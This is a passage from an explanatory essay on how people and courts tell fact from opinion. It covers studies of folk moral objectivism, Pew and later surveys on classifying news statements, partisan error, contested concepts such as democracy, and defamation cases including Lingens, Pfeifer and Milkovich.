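| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad | 61% |
| Cheating on a lifeguard exam is wrong | 58% |
| Racial discrimination is wrong | 54% |
| Giving a lot to charity anonymously is good | 36% |
| Helping a dying friend to die is permissible | 8% |
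| Early abortion is permissible | 2% |
| Embryonic stem cell research is permissible | 2% |

On average, the students leaned towards accepting the statements about abortion and stem cells, but they classified them much as they classified the statement about Sinatra. They agreed more strongly that racial discrimination is wrong than with any other statement on the list, yet nearly half called that an opinion too. Only 13 of the 50 students put all the ethical statements they rated in the same category.

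The experimenters never confronted a student with somebody who disagreed about abortion. Because they chose statements on which the students had strong views, nine in ten of the ethical disagreements were about the lifeguard exam, the bank robbery or the gunfire. The mean of 2.56 is therefore for disagreements about uncontroversial wrongs. The experimenters also replaced the gunfire with the bank robbery halfway through the experiment, and Miles Davis and Britney Spears with Sinatra and Bolton, so only some of the 50 students rated each of these statements.

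Very few students doubted themselves. Of 100 answers to the ethical disagreements, 50 got the top score, and in 49 of those the student said the *other* person was mistaken. This was probably reasonable, although it looks like a failure to treat the other person as a peer. If almost everybody thinks it is wrong to cheat on a lifeguard exam, the lone dissenter is more likely to be mistaken.

In a second experiment, 76 people judged whether there could be a correct answer, instead of choosing between "true, false or opinion". 83% said yes for the bank robbery, 22% for abortion and 17% for Sinatra. Ethics now scored 2.60 and facts 2.70, a difference that was not statistically significant, partly because the factual statement was usually about human evolution. In both experiments, people who based their morality on God gave more objectivist answers than people who didn't.

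### Whether people understood the question

When the question changed, the share of students who treated the abortion statement as having a right answer rose from 8%, including those who called it false, to 22%. Critics have argued that neither wording measures what it should. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) points out that a student who calls a moral statement true may only be agreeing with it. Someone who shares Mackie's view that all moral claims are false would call the bank-robbery statement false, and so count as believing in objective morality. A cultural relativist would also say that one of two disagreeing Princeton students was mistaken, since both belong to a culture with one dominant view of bank robbery.

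Goodwin and Darley had asked the students to explain each disagreement, and they discarded 7 of 102 answers because the student seemed to think the other person had a different situation in mind. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, reread the explanations. They judged that 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to different moral attitudes, 44% attributed it to something else and 15% were unclear. One student, for example, suggested that a person who didn't condemn the bank robber must have been imagining extreme circumstances. These percentages depend on one author's judgement, and some of the unclear explanations may have come from students who understood. Even so, probably far more than seven answers involved a misunderstanding.

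Bush and Moss also cite a study by James Beebe that asked Americans about two people who disagree over whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday. Of those asked, 45% said that both could be correct. The figure was 44% for a disagreement over whether the number of stars is even, but only 8% for one over whether New York is further north than Los Angeles. The 45% probably took "Could both be correct?" to mean "Could either be correct, for all we know?", since it is hard to believe that nearly half of Americans are relativists about what Caesar drank.

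Children's explanations support this reading. When Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues asked how two people could both be right about why a dog hadn't eaten its food, 66% of nine-year-olds said, in effect, that the reason was uncertain. One said there was no way to know.

If adults answer in the same way, some of those who said there was no correct answer about abortion may have meant only that nobody can establish what it is. People often treat "uncheckable" as if it meant "neither true nor false", and the survey can't separate the two. This explanation seems less likely for the answers about taste, because the students were quite sure that Clinton was the better speaker, and there was no missing record for them to be uncertain about.

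Using the word "objective" doesn't solve the problem. Bush and Moss asked 57 Americans what it means to say that moral truth is objective, and about 40% gave an answer close to the opposite of what philosophers mean, such as that everyone has different views.

### More relativist answers

In their own study, Pölzler and Wright tried to prevent these misunderstandings by teaching people the distinctions first. They gave 172 Americans explanations, exercises and comprehension checks, which took 45 minutes on average, and dropped 55 people who rushed or did badly. Among the remaining 117 people, 77% of answers about morality in general denied objective moral truth, as did 89% of answers about particular statements. Many of these answers made moral truth depend on what a person or a culture believes.

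Much of the difference from earlier studies comes from the scoring. When people said only one side of a moral dispute was right, Pölzler and Wright asked them about the same dispute between people from two cultures. Anyone who then said both were right counted as a cultural relativist. Without that step, the share of objectivist answers about particular statements would have been 40% instead of 11%.

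The answer options may also have biased the results. One task offered six theories of morality, four of which were denials of objective truth. Guessing would therefore produce denials two-thirds of the time, and 68% of the answers were denials. Pölzler and Wright reply that half of their participants denied objective truth almost without exception across all the tasks, which is more than guessing would explain. They also acknowledge that their statements didn't include extreme wrongs such as murder.

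Extreme wrongs do seem to produce different answers. In 2011, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked Americans about two judges who disagreed over whether a random stabbing was wrong. Participants were less willing to say that one judge must be mistaken if the judge who approved came from an Amazonian warrior tribe, and less willing still if that judge was an alien who cared only about making pentagons. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, got the same result, but also found that many people assumed the alien didn't realise that humans dislike being killed. They then rewrote the story to say that the victim was innocent and unwilling. With this version, 82% said that only the judge who condemned the act was correct when both judges were American, 74% when the other came from the tribe and 53% when the other was an alien.

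A relativist who judges people by the code of their own culture could also give the majority's answer, that the tribesman was wrong about the attacker, because the attacker in the story was an American. But the figures are still far from Pölzler and Wright's 11%. The most obvious difference is that Pölzler and Wright asked mainly about issues such as immigration and the distribution of wealth. Goodwin and Darley's students also answered differently about gunfire than about abortion. Later researchers have repeatedly found that people's answers vary with the moral issue, though it is unclear how far those answers express a view about moral truth.

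### What the answers signal

Perhaps people say "we can both be right" for social reasons. Saying taste is subjective can end an argument about food or music before it gets unpleasant. In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) propose that someone who makes a similar remark about morality signals to a listener that they will tolerate disagreement, while someone who says "one of us must be wrong" signals to allies that they will stand by their shared values. If so, the same person might well be a relativist about one issue and an objectivist about another.

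In the first study, 210 Americans read a answer from a man called John, who said either that both sides of a moral disagreement can be correct (relativism) or that at most one can (objectivism). People rated the relativist John as more tolerant and empathic, as having a better character, and as a better neighbour or friend. In the second study, 200 people compared a relativist and an objectivist. They again preferred the relativist, but thought the objectivist took morality more seriously.

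Those studies were about morality in general, and people may have been imagining only controversial issues. In a follow-up, participants were told explicitly that the speaker meant all moral issues, but 42% still thought at some point that the speaker meant only some. The third study therefore used 44 specific issues. Each of 440 people rated 16 invented respondents, some of whom shared their view of the issue. When a respondent disagreed with them, people thought better of a relativist's character than an objectivist's. When the respondent agreed with them, they thought better of the objectivist's, most clearly on incest, racial discrimination and firing into a crowd. They rated relativists as more tolerant in both cases.

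In the fourth study, 352 people gave their own view of a moral disagreement, then said how they would answer to look good to someone who agreed or disagreed with them about the issue. They chose the relativist answer more often to look good to someone who disagreed than when giving their own view, and less often to look good to someone who agreed. When the other person disagreed, 67% thought it more important to seem tolerant than committed, compared with 21% when the other person agreed.

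These four studies show that people draw conclusions from such answers and know how to use them to make a good impression, but not that people choose their own answers for that reason. The fifth study tested this with 1,094 participants in three groups. One group was told that a future participant who agreed with them would see and judge their answers, the second was told the same of a participant who disagreed, and the control group expected no judge. The three groups gave relativist answers at about the same rate.

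Moss and colleagues suggest that people may not care what an anonymous stranger on the internet thinks of them, and that everyone in the study already knew the researchers would see their answers. Both explanations are plausible. But of the five studies, only this one tested whether an audience changes what people say when nobody has asked them to impress it, and Moss and colleagues accept that their broader theory fails if an audience has no such effect. They recommend repeating the test with people who actually meet.

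## Sorting news statements into fact and opinion

Goodwin and Darley put their question about truth and opinion to a few dozen students. Pollsters have since asked thousands of people a similar question, using sentences like those in the news. The best-known test is reported in Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*. In early 2018, 5,035 American adults read twelve statements and classified each as factual, "whether you think it is accurate or not", or as an opinion, whether or not they agreed with it. Pew counted a statement as factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, and as an opinion if it reflected the values and beliefs of whoever expressed it and evidence couldn't definitively prove or disprove it.

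Pew scored ten of the statements and set two aside as borderline. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, put the same ten to 2,500 Americans in March 2019 and added two of their own, one about the age of the Earth and one about diversity. The table shortens some of the statements and gives the percentage of people who classified each one correctly, according to the researchers' scoring key.

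| Statement | Key | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal immigrants have some constitutional rights | Factual | 54 | 54 |
| ISIS lost a significant portion of its territory in 2017 | Factual | 68 | 73 |
| Barack Obama was born in the United States | Factual | 77 | 70 |
| US health costs per person are the developed world's highest | Factual | 76 | 78 |
| Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid take the largest share of the budget | Factual | 57 | 51 |
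| The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old | Factual | – | 26 |
| Illegal immigrants are a very big problem | Opinion | 68 | 59 |
| Abortion should be legal in most cases | Opinion | 80 | 73 |
| A $15 minimum wage is essential for the economy | Opinion | 73 | 69 |
| Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient | Opinion | 71 | 61 |
| Democracy is the greatest form of government | Opinion | 69 | 58 |
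| Diversity helps make America great | Opinion | – | 48 |

The average score in 2019 was 59.9%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin for every statement. Mettler and Mondak report that 45.7% of their respondents did no better than chance, meaning that they got six or fewer of the twelve right. If everyone had tossed coins, about 61% would have scored that low and the rest would have done better by luck, so 45.7% is not the share of people who were guessing. The lower figure shows that people did know something about the distinction, though not much.

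### Partisan mistakes and other mistakes

Many of the mistakes were partisan, with supporters of each party more likely to call a statement factual when it favored their own side. In 2018, Pew Research Center found that 89% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans called the statement about Obama's birthplace factual. Half of Republicans, but only 19% of Democrats, called it factual that illegal immigrants are a very big problem.

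Mettler and Mondak wanted to know how much of the error was partisan. They treated six of their twelve statements as helpful to Democrats and six as helpful to Republicans, with three factual statements and three opinions on each side. An answer favours a party if it calls one of that party's statements factual or one of the other party's statements an opinion. A perfect set of answers therefore favours each party six times. They then divided each person's performance into three parts:

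- accuracy = (right answers − wrong answers) / 12
- partisan error = (answers favouring own party − answers favouring the other party) / 12
- other error = 1 − accuracy − partisan error

If either of the first two is negative, it counts as zero. Suppose a Democrat gets eight statements right and four wrong, and three of the four mistakes favour Democrats. Her accuracy is 4/12. Her answers favour Democrats eight times (the six in a perfect set, plus three, minus one) and Republicans four times, so her partisan error is also 4/12. The remaining third is other error. Someone who is just guessing should make about as many mistakes against their own party as for it, so only the surplus counts as partisan.

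On average, accuracy was 26.9%, partisan error 28.5% and other error 44.6%. Mettler and Mondak acknowledge that the first two figures are somewhat too high, because the zero rule rewards good luck without penalising bad luck. Even so, both figures are more than double the 11% or so that pure guessing would produce for each.

People who knew more about politics, or had more education, made fewer nonpartisan errors but about as many partisan ones. The more warmly people felt about their own party's politicians compared with the other party's, the more partisan errors they made. This effect was stronger among Republicans.

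### The age of the Earth

The statement that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old is a factual claim, but a false one, because the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Only 26% of people called the statement factual. Guessing can't explain this, because guessers would have scored 50%. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many people were thinking something like "they're wrong, but they're entitled to their opinion."

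That seems likely, because Pew had found the same habit in 2018. Pew asked people who called a statement factual whether it was also accurate, and they overwhelmingly said yes. When people called a factual statement an opinion, they usually disagreed with it. They seem to have used "factual" to mean "true", as the schoolroom definition does, despite being told not to. All five factual statements in 2018 were accurate, so a well-informed person who made this mistake every time could still score five out of five. The statement about the Earth is the only one of the twelve that such a person would misclassify.

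Some people may have had a better reason for answering "opinion". A Christian who believes in a young Earth because of the Bible may think of that belief as a matter of faith. If he also thinks that God made the rocks look old, no dating of rocks will count against it by his standards. The claim is then factual, but he and a geologist have no way to check it that both accept. The survey had no category for such claims, only one for claims that evidence can settle and one for claims that express values. The two borderline statements from 2018 also fit neither category. The first, that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism, is a factual claim about what would happen and is hard to check. The second, that voter fraud has "undermined" the results of American elections, is a mixed question, because people can agree on the number of fraudulent votes and disagree about how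 many it takes to undermine a result. Most people called both statements opinions.

The statement about the Earth also distorts the measure of partisan error. Mettler and Mondak counted it among the statements that help Republicans, so a Democrat who calls it an opinion simply because it's false is recorded as favouring their own party, while a Republican who does the same is recorded as favouring the other party. Since 74% of people called the statement an opinion, some of what looks like partisanship, or the lack of it, is just how people treat false statements.

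Europeans found the task at least as hard. In July 2019, 6,643 people in ten EU countries classified six statements about the European Union, three factual and three opinions, with the question worded as in the American survey. They got 3.39 right on average, compared with 3 expected from guessing. About 7.5% got all six right, compared with an expected 1.6%. They most often misclassified the opinion that climate change is one of the biggest challenges for the EU today, which 58% called factual. Again, people seem to have used "opinion" for whatever they didn't believe. Those who called a true factual statement an opinion agreed with it only 25% of the time, on average, while those who correctly identified an opinion agreed with it 54% of the time.

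People who trusted the news media did better than others on the European factual statements and worse on the opinions, because they called more statements of both kinds factual. In 2018, 39% of Americans with a lot of trust in national news organisations identified all five factual statements as factual, compared with 18% of those with little or no trust. Some of that gap may come from a greater readiness to call statements factual rather than a better ability to tell fact from opinion.

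### Answering a question nobody asked

If people call a statement an opinion to show that they reject it, giving them another way to reject it should change their answers. Graham and Yair (2025), in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, tested this in two experiments in the United States in 2021 and two in Israel in 2022, with 10,614 people in total. They compare the problem to rating a restaurant with excellent food and terrible service. Some customers who are asked only about the food will mark it down because of the service. Asking about the service first lets them complain about it and then rate the food fairly.

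The control groups only classified statements as fact or opinion. The other groups first said whether each statement was accurate or whether they agreed with it. The American statements included the one about Obama's birthplace. The Israeli statements included claims that rocket fire from Gaza was at its lowest in 15 years and that the Bennett-Lapid government was one of the worst ever.

Asking the extra question reduced the gap between political opponents in all four experiments, and the reduction was statistically significant in three. Graham and Yair estimate that the usual method inflates the gap by 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel. A real American gap of 10 percentage points would be measured as 15 or 16.

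Graham and Yair had also expected people to become more accurate, but this didn't happen. An invented example shows why. Suppose that 90 of 100 Democrats and 60 of 100 Republicans call the statement about Obama's birthplace factual when they are asked only whether it is fact or opinion. Five of the Republicans who said "opinion" knew that records could settle where he was born, but wanted to express their doubts about him. If they are first asked whether the statement is accurate, they say no and then correctly call it factual. Graham and Yair call what these five knew "hidden knowledge". Five of the Democrats who said "factual" only meant that they believed the statement. Once they have said that it is accurate, they think about the second question and wrongly answer "opinion". This is "hidden ignorance", which their earlier correct answers had concealed. The gap between the parties shrinks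 from 30 points to 20, but the number of people who answer correctly stays at 150 out of 200.

Graham and Yair's suggestion that people were being insincere is less certain. The customer who marks down the food isn't necessarily lying, and may think the question is about the whole meal. Similarly, someone who hasn't yet been asked whether a statement is true may assume that this is what the researcher wants to know. Asking about truth first would then work by making the second question clearer. Many of the Princeton students also seem to have misunderstood their task.

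Researchers also disagree about how often people give insincere answers on political surveys. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) challenges influential work suggesting that much apparent partisan bias is insincere. *A Measurement Gap?* (2025) finds that some features of commercial surveys exaggerate the difference between what the two parties' supporters know, and that the gaps are about 40% smaller without them. It attributes the exaggeration mainly to people who don't know the answer and guess in their party's favour, rather than to people who know it and deliberately give the wrong one. Graham later offered some people $2 for correctly guessing an economic figure that the government hadn't yet published. If they had been exaggerating to make a political point, the money should have made their answers less partisan. But insincerity didn't explain the partisan answers, according to PsyPost's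 *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*.

### How much is "a significant portion"?

All these studies treat the researchers' answer key as correct, but some of its classifications are doubtful. For example, it counts "Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient" as an opinion. But auditors can compare what a public and a private hospital spend on the same operation, so there is some reason to call it factual. It is a mixed question, as is the statement about the minimum wage. Obama's birthplace is purely a question of fact, so the 30% of people who called it a matter of opinion in 2019 were wrong.

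The statement that ISIS lost "a significant portion" of its territory counts as factual, but "significant" has no set threshold. Mettler and Mondak accept this criticism and say they would now classify the statement as borderline. They kept it in their results because ISIS had lost 95% of its territory by the end of 2017, which is hard to call insignificant. Of the 129 people who classified the other eleven statements correctly, only seven called this one an opinion. Leaving the item out would lower the average score to 58.8%, so it doesn't explain the low scores.

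Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to tell whether an argument over a word like "significant" is about anything more than the word. On his account, a dispute is verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what an expression means. In an example he takes from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who agree about how the man and the squirrel moved can disagree only about what "go round" means.

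It is often hard to say exactly what we mean by a word, so Chalmers suggests banning the word instead of defining it. The two sides then look for a part of their original dispute that they can state without the word and still disagree about. If they find one, the dispute wasn't just verbal, but if they can't, it probably was.

Suppose one newspaper reader says that ISIS lost a significant portion of its territory and another denies it. If they stop using the word "significant", they have to say how much it lost. If one says 95% and the other says 20%, they have a factual dispute that maps will settle. If both say 95%, the second reader may explain that ISIS can organise attacks abroad without holding any cities, which may also be a factual dispute, though not about territory. Or he may only add that he wouldn't call a loss significant unless it was total, and then they can stop. The same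 sentence can therefore start a factual dispute between some people and a verbal one between others.

This test works even if the epistemicists are right that vague words have sharp boundaries. Chalmers points out that two people who agree on a man's height but argue about whether he is tall would still be having a verbal dispute, because the one who was right would be right only about the word "tall."

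Sometimes the word itself matters. If a treaty bans torture, it makes a great difference whether an interrogation counts as "torture", even to people who agree on exactly what the interrogators did.

The test can also mislead us about basic moral words. Suppose two people disagree about whether abortion should be legal, but cannot use "should", "right", "wrong" or any similar word. They may be unable to say what they disagree about. Chalmers thinks this would show only that they had run out of words, not that their dispute was verbal.

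### What counts as a democracy

"Democracy is the greatest form of government" is an evaluative claim, and the answer key rightly lists it as an opinion. About a third of Democrats and a third of Republicans still called it factual in 2018, perhaps because few people they know would deny it. People have also argued for centuries over what "democracy" means, and some philosophers think no definition could end the argument.

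Gallie (1956) introduced the term "essentially contested concepts" for concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes". He began with an imaginary sport, something like skittles, in which the team that plays best is the champion, but there are no points or judges. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and others on height or spin. Each team's supporters call their own side "the champions" and try to win over everyone else, so they disagree about what good bowling is as well as who does it best.

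Five conditions define such a concept:

1. It praises some achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders.
4. What counts as achieving it can change with circumstances, in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word and has some understanding of their reasons.

Democracy seems to meet all five. Gallie lists three views of what it mainly is: the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, the equal chance of every citizen to reach political office, and the active participation of citizens in political life at every level. One country might regularly vote its governments out, while its citizens do nothing political between elections. Another might have no competing parties, while its people run their towns and workplaces through weekly meetings. Which country is more democratic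 depends on which part of democracy matters most.

Gallie added two further conditions to answer the objection that these people are using one word for two things, like the people arguing about the squirrel. All sides must accept the authority of some original example, and competition between them must plausibly help to develop what was good in it. In the imaginary sport, every team learned its style by imitating the same admired players. The rival users of "democracy" likewise look back to a long tradition of revolts against inequality, including the French Revolution. Gallie was less sure that democracy meets the second condition, and wondered whether competition over the word might just make conflicts between nations worse.

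We can try banning the word here too. Let "democracy-1" be the power to remove governments and "democracy-2" be active participation. The two disputants may well agree that the first country has more democracy-1 and the second has more democracy-2. But they will probably still disagree about which is more worth having, and perhaps about which the revolutionaries of 1789 were fighting for. So Gallie seems right that their argument isn't just a confusion. However, they can continue it without the word "democracy", as one dispute about values and another about history, so the contest over the word looks less essential than he thought.

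The philosopher John Gray objected that the theory makes it impossible to settle such disputes rationally and leads to relativism. Gallie said that no argument can resolve them, but he also insisted that people can support their side with perfectly respectable arguments and evidence. Someone who cares most about participation might learn that local bosses dominate the weekly meetings, and come to value secret ballots more. That would be a good reason to change her mind, even though it wouldn't persuade everyone.

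People can also appear to agree when they don't. Two people may both say that democracy is the greatest form of government, but one may be praising elections and the other weekly meetings.

### Correcting a mixture of fact and opinion

If a politician says that gun deaths doubled last year and that the government's gun laws are a disgrace, a fact-checker can check only the first claim. In an experiment on gun policy with 152 people, a fact-check did less to correct a false statement when the message also contained opinions. In a second experiment, with 561 people, the correction worked only for those who were good at telling which statements could be checked. Those who were bad at it came to think the false information was *more* accurate, especially if it suited their politics. A third experiment, with 389 people, suggested that the problem came more from what people wanted to believe than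 from a real inability to recognise a factual claim, which weakens the case for better teaching.

Merpert and colleagues found in 2018 that a 15-minute online exercise made people in Argentina better at spotting checkable claims. An exercise like this should help people who don't know how to tell checkable claims from opinions, but it's less likely to help those who know the difference and ignore it when a correction is unwelcome.

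The distinction also affects which claims fact-checkers examine. According to Tech Policy Press' *Some Facts About Fact-Checking*, the fact-checking programme run by Meta, the owner of Facebook, used more than 90 outside organisations at its peak, and they prioritised "provably false claims". Facebook exempted posts that it classified as opinion. Mirny (2023), in *Antecedents to and Consequences of Claim Objectivity*, says that this allowed posts denying climate change to spread under the label of opinion. Whether human activity is warming the planet is a factual question, so an exemption meant for value judgements protected a factual claim.

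In Mirny's experiments, people judged claims to be more objective if they had seen them before, so repetition alone might make a slogan seem factual. They also remembered the sources of factual claims less well than the sources of opinions, which could make it harder to discount a false claim after learning that its source is unreliable.

### Turning a factual question into a moral one

Most Americans think Republican and Democratic voters can't agree even on basic facts. When Pew Research Center (2025) asked these people why, 53% said a major reason was that the two sides get different information, and 67% said a major reason was that they interpret the same information differently. For example, one side might accept a fact but deny that it matters.

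Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015), in *The Psychological Advantage of Unfalsifiability*, tested whether people are more likely to treat an issue as a matter of opinion when facts threaten their views. They gave 174 Americans what looked like scientific findings for or against same-sex marriage. The issue is a mixed question, since it could matter how children of same-sex couples fare, but many people on both sides also appeal to principles. Both supporters and opponents were more likely to say the issue was one of moral opinion when the findings went against their view, and more likely to say it was about facts when the findings supported it.

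There's nothing wrong with basing a view of marriage on principle. Someone who thinks that gay couples have a right to marry can consistently say that research on children is irrelevant, just as someone who agrees with Kant about the island can ignore studies of deterrence. But then the research should be irrelevant whatever it finds. The answers in the experiment are suspicious because participants judged the relevance of the evidence by its result.

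In a similar experiment with 117 religious people, some read an article critical of religion and others read a neutral one. Among the most devout, those who read the critical article gave more untestable reasons for their belief, such as blind faith, than those who read the neutral one. Friesen and colleagues call this the defensive use of untestable beliefs.

They also describe an offensive use, in which people hold a belief more strongly, or attack opponents more harshly, because evidence can't prove them wrong. Two of the researchers describe their tests of this in *Why People "Fly from Facts"*, an article in Scientific American. They told some highly religious people that God's existence would always be untestable, and others that science might one day investigate it. The first group then reported stronger belief in comforting ideas, such as that God was looking out for them. In a study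 of 179 Americans during Barack Obama's presidency, the researchers reminded about half the participants that much of his performance could be tested empirically. Everyone then rated him on matters such as job creation. The gap between supporters' and opponents' ratings was about 40% smaller in the reminded group.

According to The Psychologist, the researchers speculate that beliefs may gradually lose their connection with evidence as people keep defending them in this way. The experiments can't show this, because each recorded only an immediate reaction. The result about Obama suggests that the process can also reverse. The reminder only made people think that somebody could check, without giving them any new information about jobs.

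## How courts tell a provable statement from a value judgement

Judges in defamation cases have to sort provable statements from value judgements, as pollsters ask people to do, but a judge's answer can decide who wins. Defamation is the publication of something false that damages a person's reputation, so a defendant who shows that the statement was true normally wins. A newspaper that wrote "The mayor took £10,000 from a builder" may be able to prove it with bank records and witnesses. But no witness could establish that "The mayor is a disgrace", so a newspaper that had to prove it would always lose.

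Jurors would have trouble with the second sentence too. In *Ollman v. Evans* (1984), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned that jurors who can't verify a statement may decide the case by whether they approve of the statement, its author or its subject.

### What Lingens had to prove

In October 1975, four days after an Austrian general election, the Nazi-hunter Simon Wiesenthal revealed that Friedrich Peter, the leader of the Freedom Party, had served in an SS brigade that massacred civilians in Russia. Peter admitted serving in the brigade but denied taking part in the killings. The Chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, defended Peter on television and accused Wiesenthal of "mafia methods". Before the election, many Austrians had expected Kreisky to need Peter's party to stay in power.

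The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Lingens v. Austria* (1986) describes two magazine articles in which the journalist Peter Michael Lingens attacked Kreisky. Lingens wrote that if anyone else had made Kreisky's remarks, people would probably call them "the basest opportunism", but he added that Kreisky believed what he was saying. He also called Kreisky's behaviour "immoral" and "undignified", and said that one could criticise it only on irrational grounds. Ayer had a similar view of moral criticism in general.

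Kreisky brought a private prosecution. Article 111 of the Austrian Criminal Code made it an offence to accuse someone of a contemptible character, or of dishonourable or immoral behaviour that would lower them in public esteem. Anyone who printed such an accusation had to prove it was true or risk a fine or up to a year in prison, while someone who made it to only a few people could escape punishment by showing good reason to believe it.

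The Vienna Regional Court convicted Lingens. The court said Kreisky's attitude to the Nazis' victims and collaborators was ambiguous and allowed different conclusions, so it was "logically impossible" for Lingens to show that his interpretation was the only one. An appeal court ordered a new trial because of a procedural question, but the Regional Court convicted him again. His final fine was 15,000 schillings.

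The European Court of Human Rights unanimously held that Austria had violated Lingens's freedom of expression. It said that one can demonstrate that facts exist, but that "the truth of value-judgments is not susceptible of proof". Nobody disputed what Kreisky had said and done, or that Lingens had written in good faith. The only thing left to prove was that Kreisky's behaviour deserved the words Lingens had used, and no defendant could prove that. The courts in Vienna had found Lingens guilty because he couldn't prove his claim. The European Court agreed that he couldn't, and concluded that the law shouldn't have required him to.

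The Court didn't say that calling Kreisky "immoral" was neither true nor false, and its reasoning didn't depend on that claim. A judge who was sure that Kreisky had behaved immorally could still accept that no document would prove it to Kreisky's supporters.

The Court's remark about facts is less careful, since many facts can't be demonstrated either. One of the three expressions, "the basest opportunism", may involve such a fact. The Vienna Court of Appeal took it to mean acting for a particular purpose with complete disregard for morality. Whether Kreisky defended Peter to keep a possible coalition partner is a factual question about his motives, however hard it is to answer. "Opportunism" therefore seems to be a thick concept, like "cruel", but the Court classed it with "immoral" and "undignified" without discussing the difference.

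### Value judgements with too little behind them

In the late 1990s, the European Court of Human Rights began to require that a value judgement have a sufficient factual basis. The speaker doesn't have to prove that the judgement is right, but there must be some facts that could reasonably lead a person to make it. Without this requirement, a newspaper could call a blameless person a monster and then argue that nobody can prove such things.

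The Court applied this rule to a dispute between an Austrian journalist, Karl Pfeifer, and a right-wing magazine. Pfeifer had written a critique of an article by a professor, P. Prosecutors later charged P. under Austria's law against Nazi activity, and P. killed himself before the trial. The magazine's editor then wrote that Pfeifer belonged to a "hunting society" that had driven P. to his death.

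Pfeifer sued. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Pfeifer v. Austria* (2007), the first Austrian court to hear the case treated the claim that he had helped cause P.'s death as a statement of fact, and found that the publisher had offered no proof of a causal link. The court said that even as a value judgement, the accusation went far beyond what the known facts could support, which were that Pfeifer had written one commentary, that P. had faced charges and that P. had died. A higher Austrian court accepted the magazine's defence, but the European Court sided with Pfeifer for much the same two reasons as the first court.

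It seems right to classify the causal claim as factual, though what drives somebody to suicide may be no easier to establish than what caused the First World War. The second reason is harder to apply because "sufficient" has no set threshold. Judges have to decide how harsh a conclusion the facts can support, and people with different values will set the limit in different places. The rule therefore brings back a little of the difficulty that the Lingens judgment removed.

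### A wrestling coach and an accusation of perjury

American courts reached a similar position from a different starting point. In 1974 a fight broke out at a high-school wrestling match in Maple Heights, Ohio, and several people were hurt. The home coach, Michael Milkovich, testified at a hearing held by the state's school athletics association, which censured him and barred his team from the next state tournament. Some parents and wrestlers sued, Milkovich testified again, and a judge overturned the ban.

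The next day a local newspaper ran a column by Theodore Diadiun under the headline "Maple beat the law with the 'big lie'". Diadiun had been at the match and at the association's hearing, but not in court. He wrote that anyone who saw the match "knows in his heart" that Milkovich and the school superintendent had lied after swearing to tell the truth. Lying under oath is the crime of perjury, so Milkovich sued.

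The case lasted nearly 15 years, and the Ohio Supreme Court classified the column first as fact and then as opinion. In 1984, ruling on Milkovich's claim, it said that Diadiun had made factual assertions. Two years later, ruling on the superintendent's claim, it said that the same column was opinion protected by the US Constitution.

Many lower courts then believed that the Constitution protected all opinions. They relied on a remark in *Gertz v. Robert Welch*, a 1974 Supreme Court case, that under the First Amendment "there is no such thing as a false idea". The D.C. Circuit took this to mean that the law protects opinions because an opinion can't be false. This is a much stronger claim than the European Court's, which is about whether value judgements can be proved.

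In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reading. The remark in *Gertz* meant only that open debate is the way to correct bad ideas, and it didn't exempt everything a writer might label "opinion". Opinions often imply facts. If someone says, "In my opinion John Jones is a liar," listeners will assume that the speaker knows of some lie, and Jones's reputation will suffer as much as it would without the words "in my opinion".

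The Court thought its existing rules protected opinions well enough. In a case against the news media about a matter of public concern, the plaintiff has to prove that the statement is false, so a newspaper isn't liable for a statement that nobody could prove false. In the Court's example, Mayor Jones couldn't sue a writer for saying that he shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin, but he could sue over "In my opinion Mayor Jones is a liar". The law also protects words that no reasonable reader would take as stating actual facts. In an earlier case, people at a public meeting had called a property developer's hard bargaining "blackmail", and the Court held that a newspaper did not accuse him of a crime by reporting this.

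The Court decided, seven to two, that neither rule protected Diadiun's column. Diadiun seemed to mean the accusation seriously, and a jury could check it by comparing what Milkovich told the association with what he later told the judge. The comparison might not be enough on its own, since a witness can change his story without lying, but juries often have to decide what a witness knew. The Court sent the case back to Ohio without saying whether Milkovich had lied.

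The encyclopedia entry *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co. 497 U.S. 1 (1990)* says that journalists widely misunderstood the ruling, which the *Los Angeles Times* called a "huge setback" for the press. Justice William Brennan would probably have agreed. Although he dissented, he thought the majority had stated the law "almost entirely correctly" and that statements of pure opinion were as protected as before.

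Brennan disagreed about the column. He argued that readers could tell Diadiun hadn't been in court, and that Diadiun used words like "apparently" where he ran out of facts. Brennan compared him to someone who meets Jones for the first time and says that Jones claims to be 25 but looks 16, so they think he lied about his age. Jones couldn't win a defamation suit by producing a birth certificate, because the speaker claimed only to have drawn a conclusion from his looks, not to know his age. The principle is persuasive, but Diadiun also wrote "knows in his heart", which suggests more certainty than a guess.

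### The four factors of *Ollman*

In calling Diadiun's column opinion, the Ohio court had used a test from *Ollman v. Evans*. That case began in 1978, when the newspaper columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak attacked the nomination of Bertell Ollman, a Marxist, to head a politics department at the University of Maryland. The D.C. Circuit said that no mechanical rule could separate fact from opinion, and it told judges to weigh four things:

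1. whether the words have a precise meaning that people generally share
2. whether anyone could verify the statement
3. what the rest of the article leads readers to expect
4. what kind of publication or occasion it is

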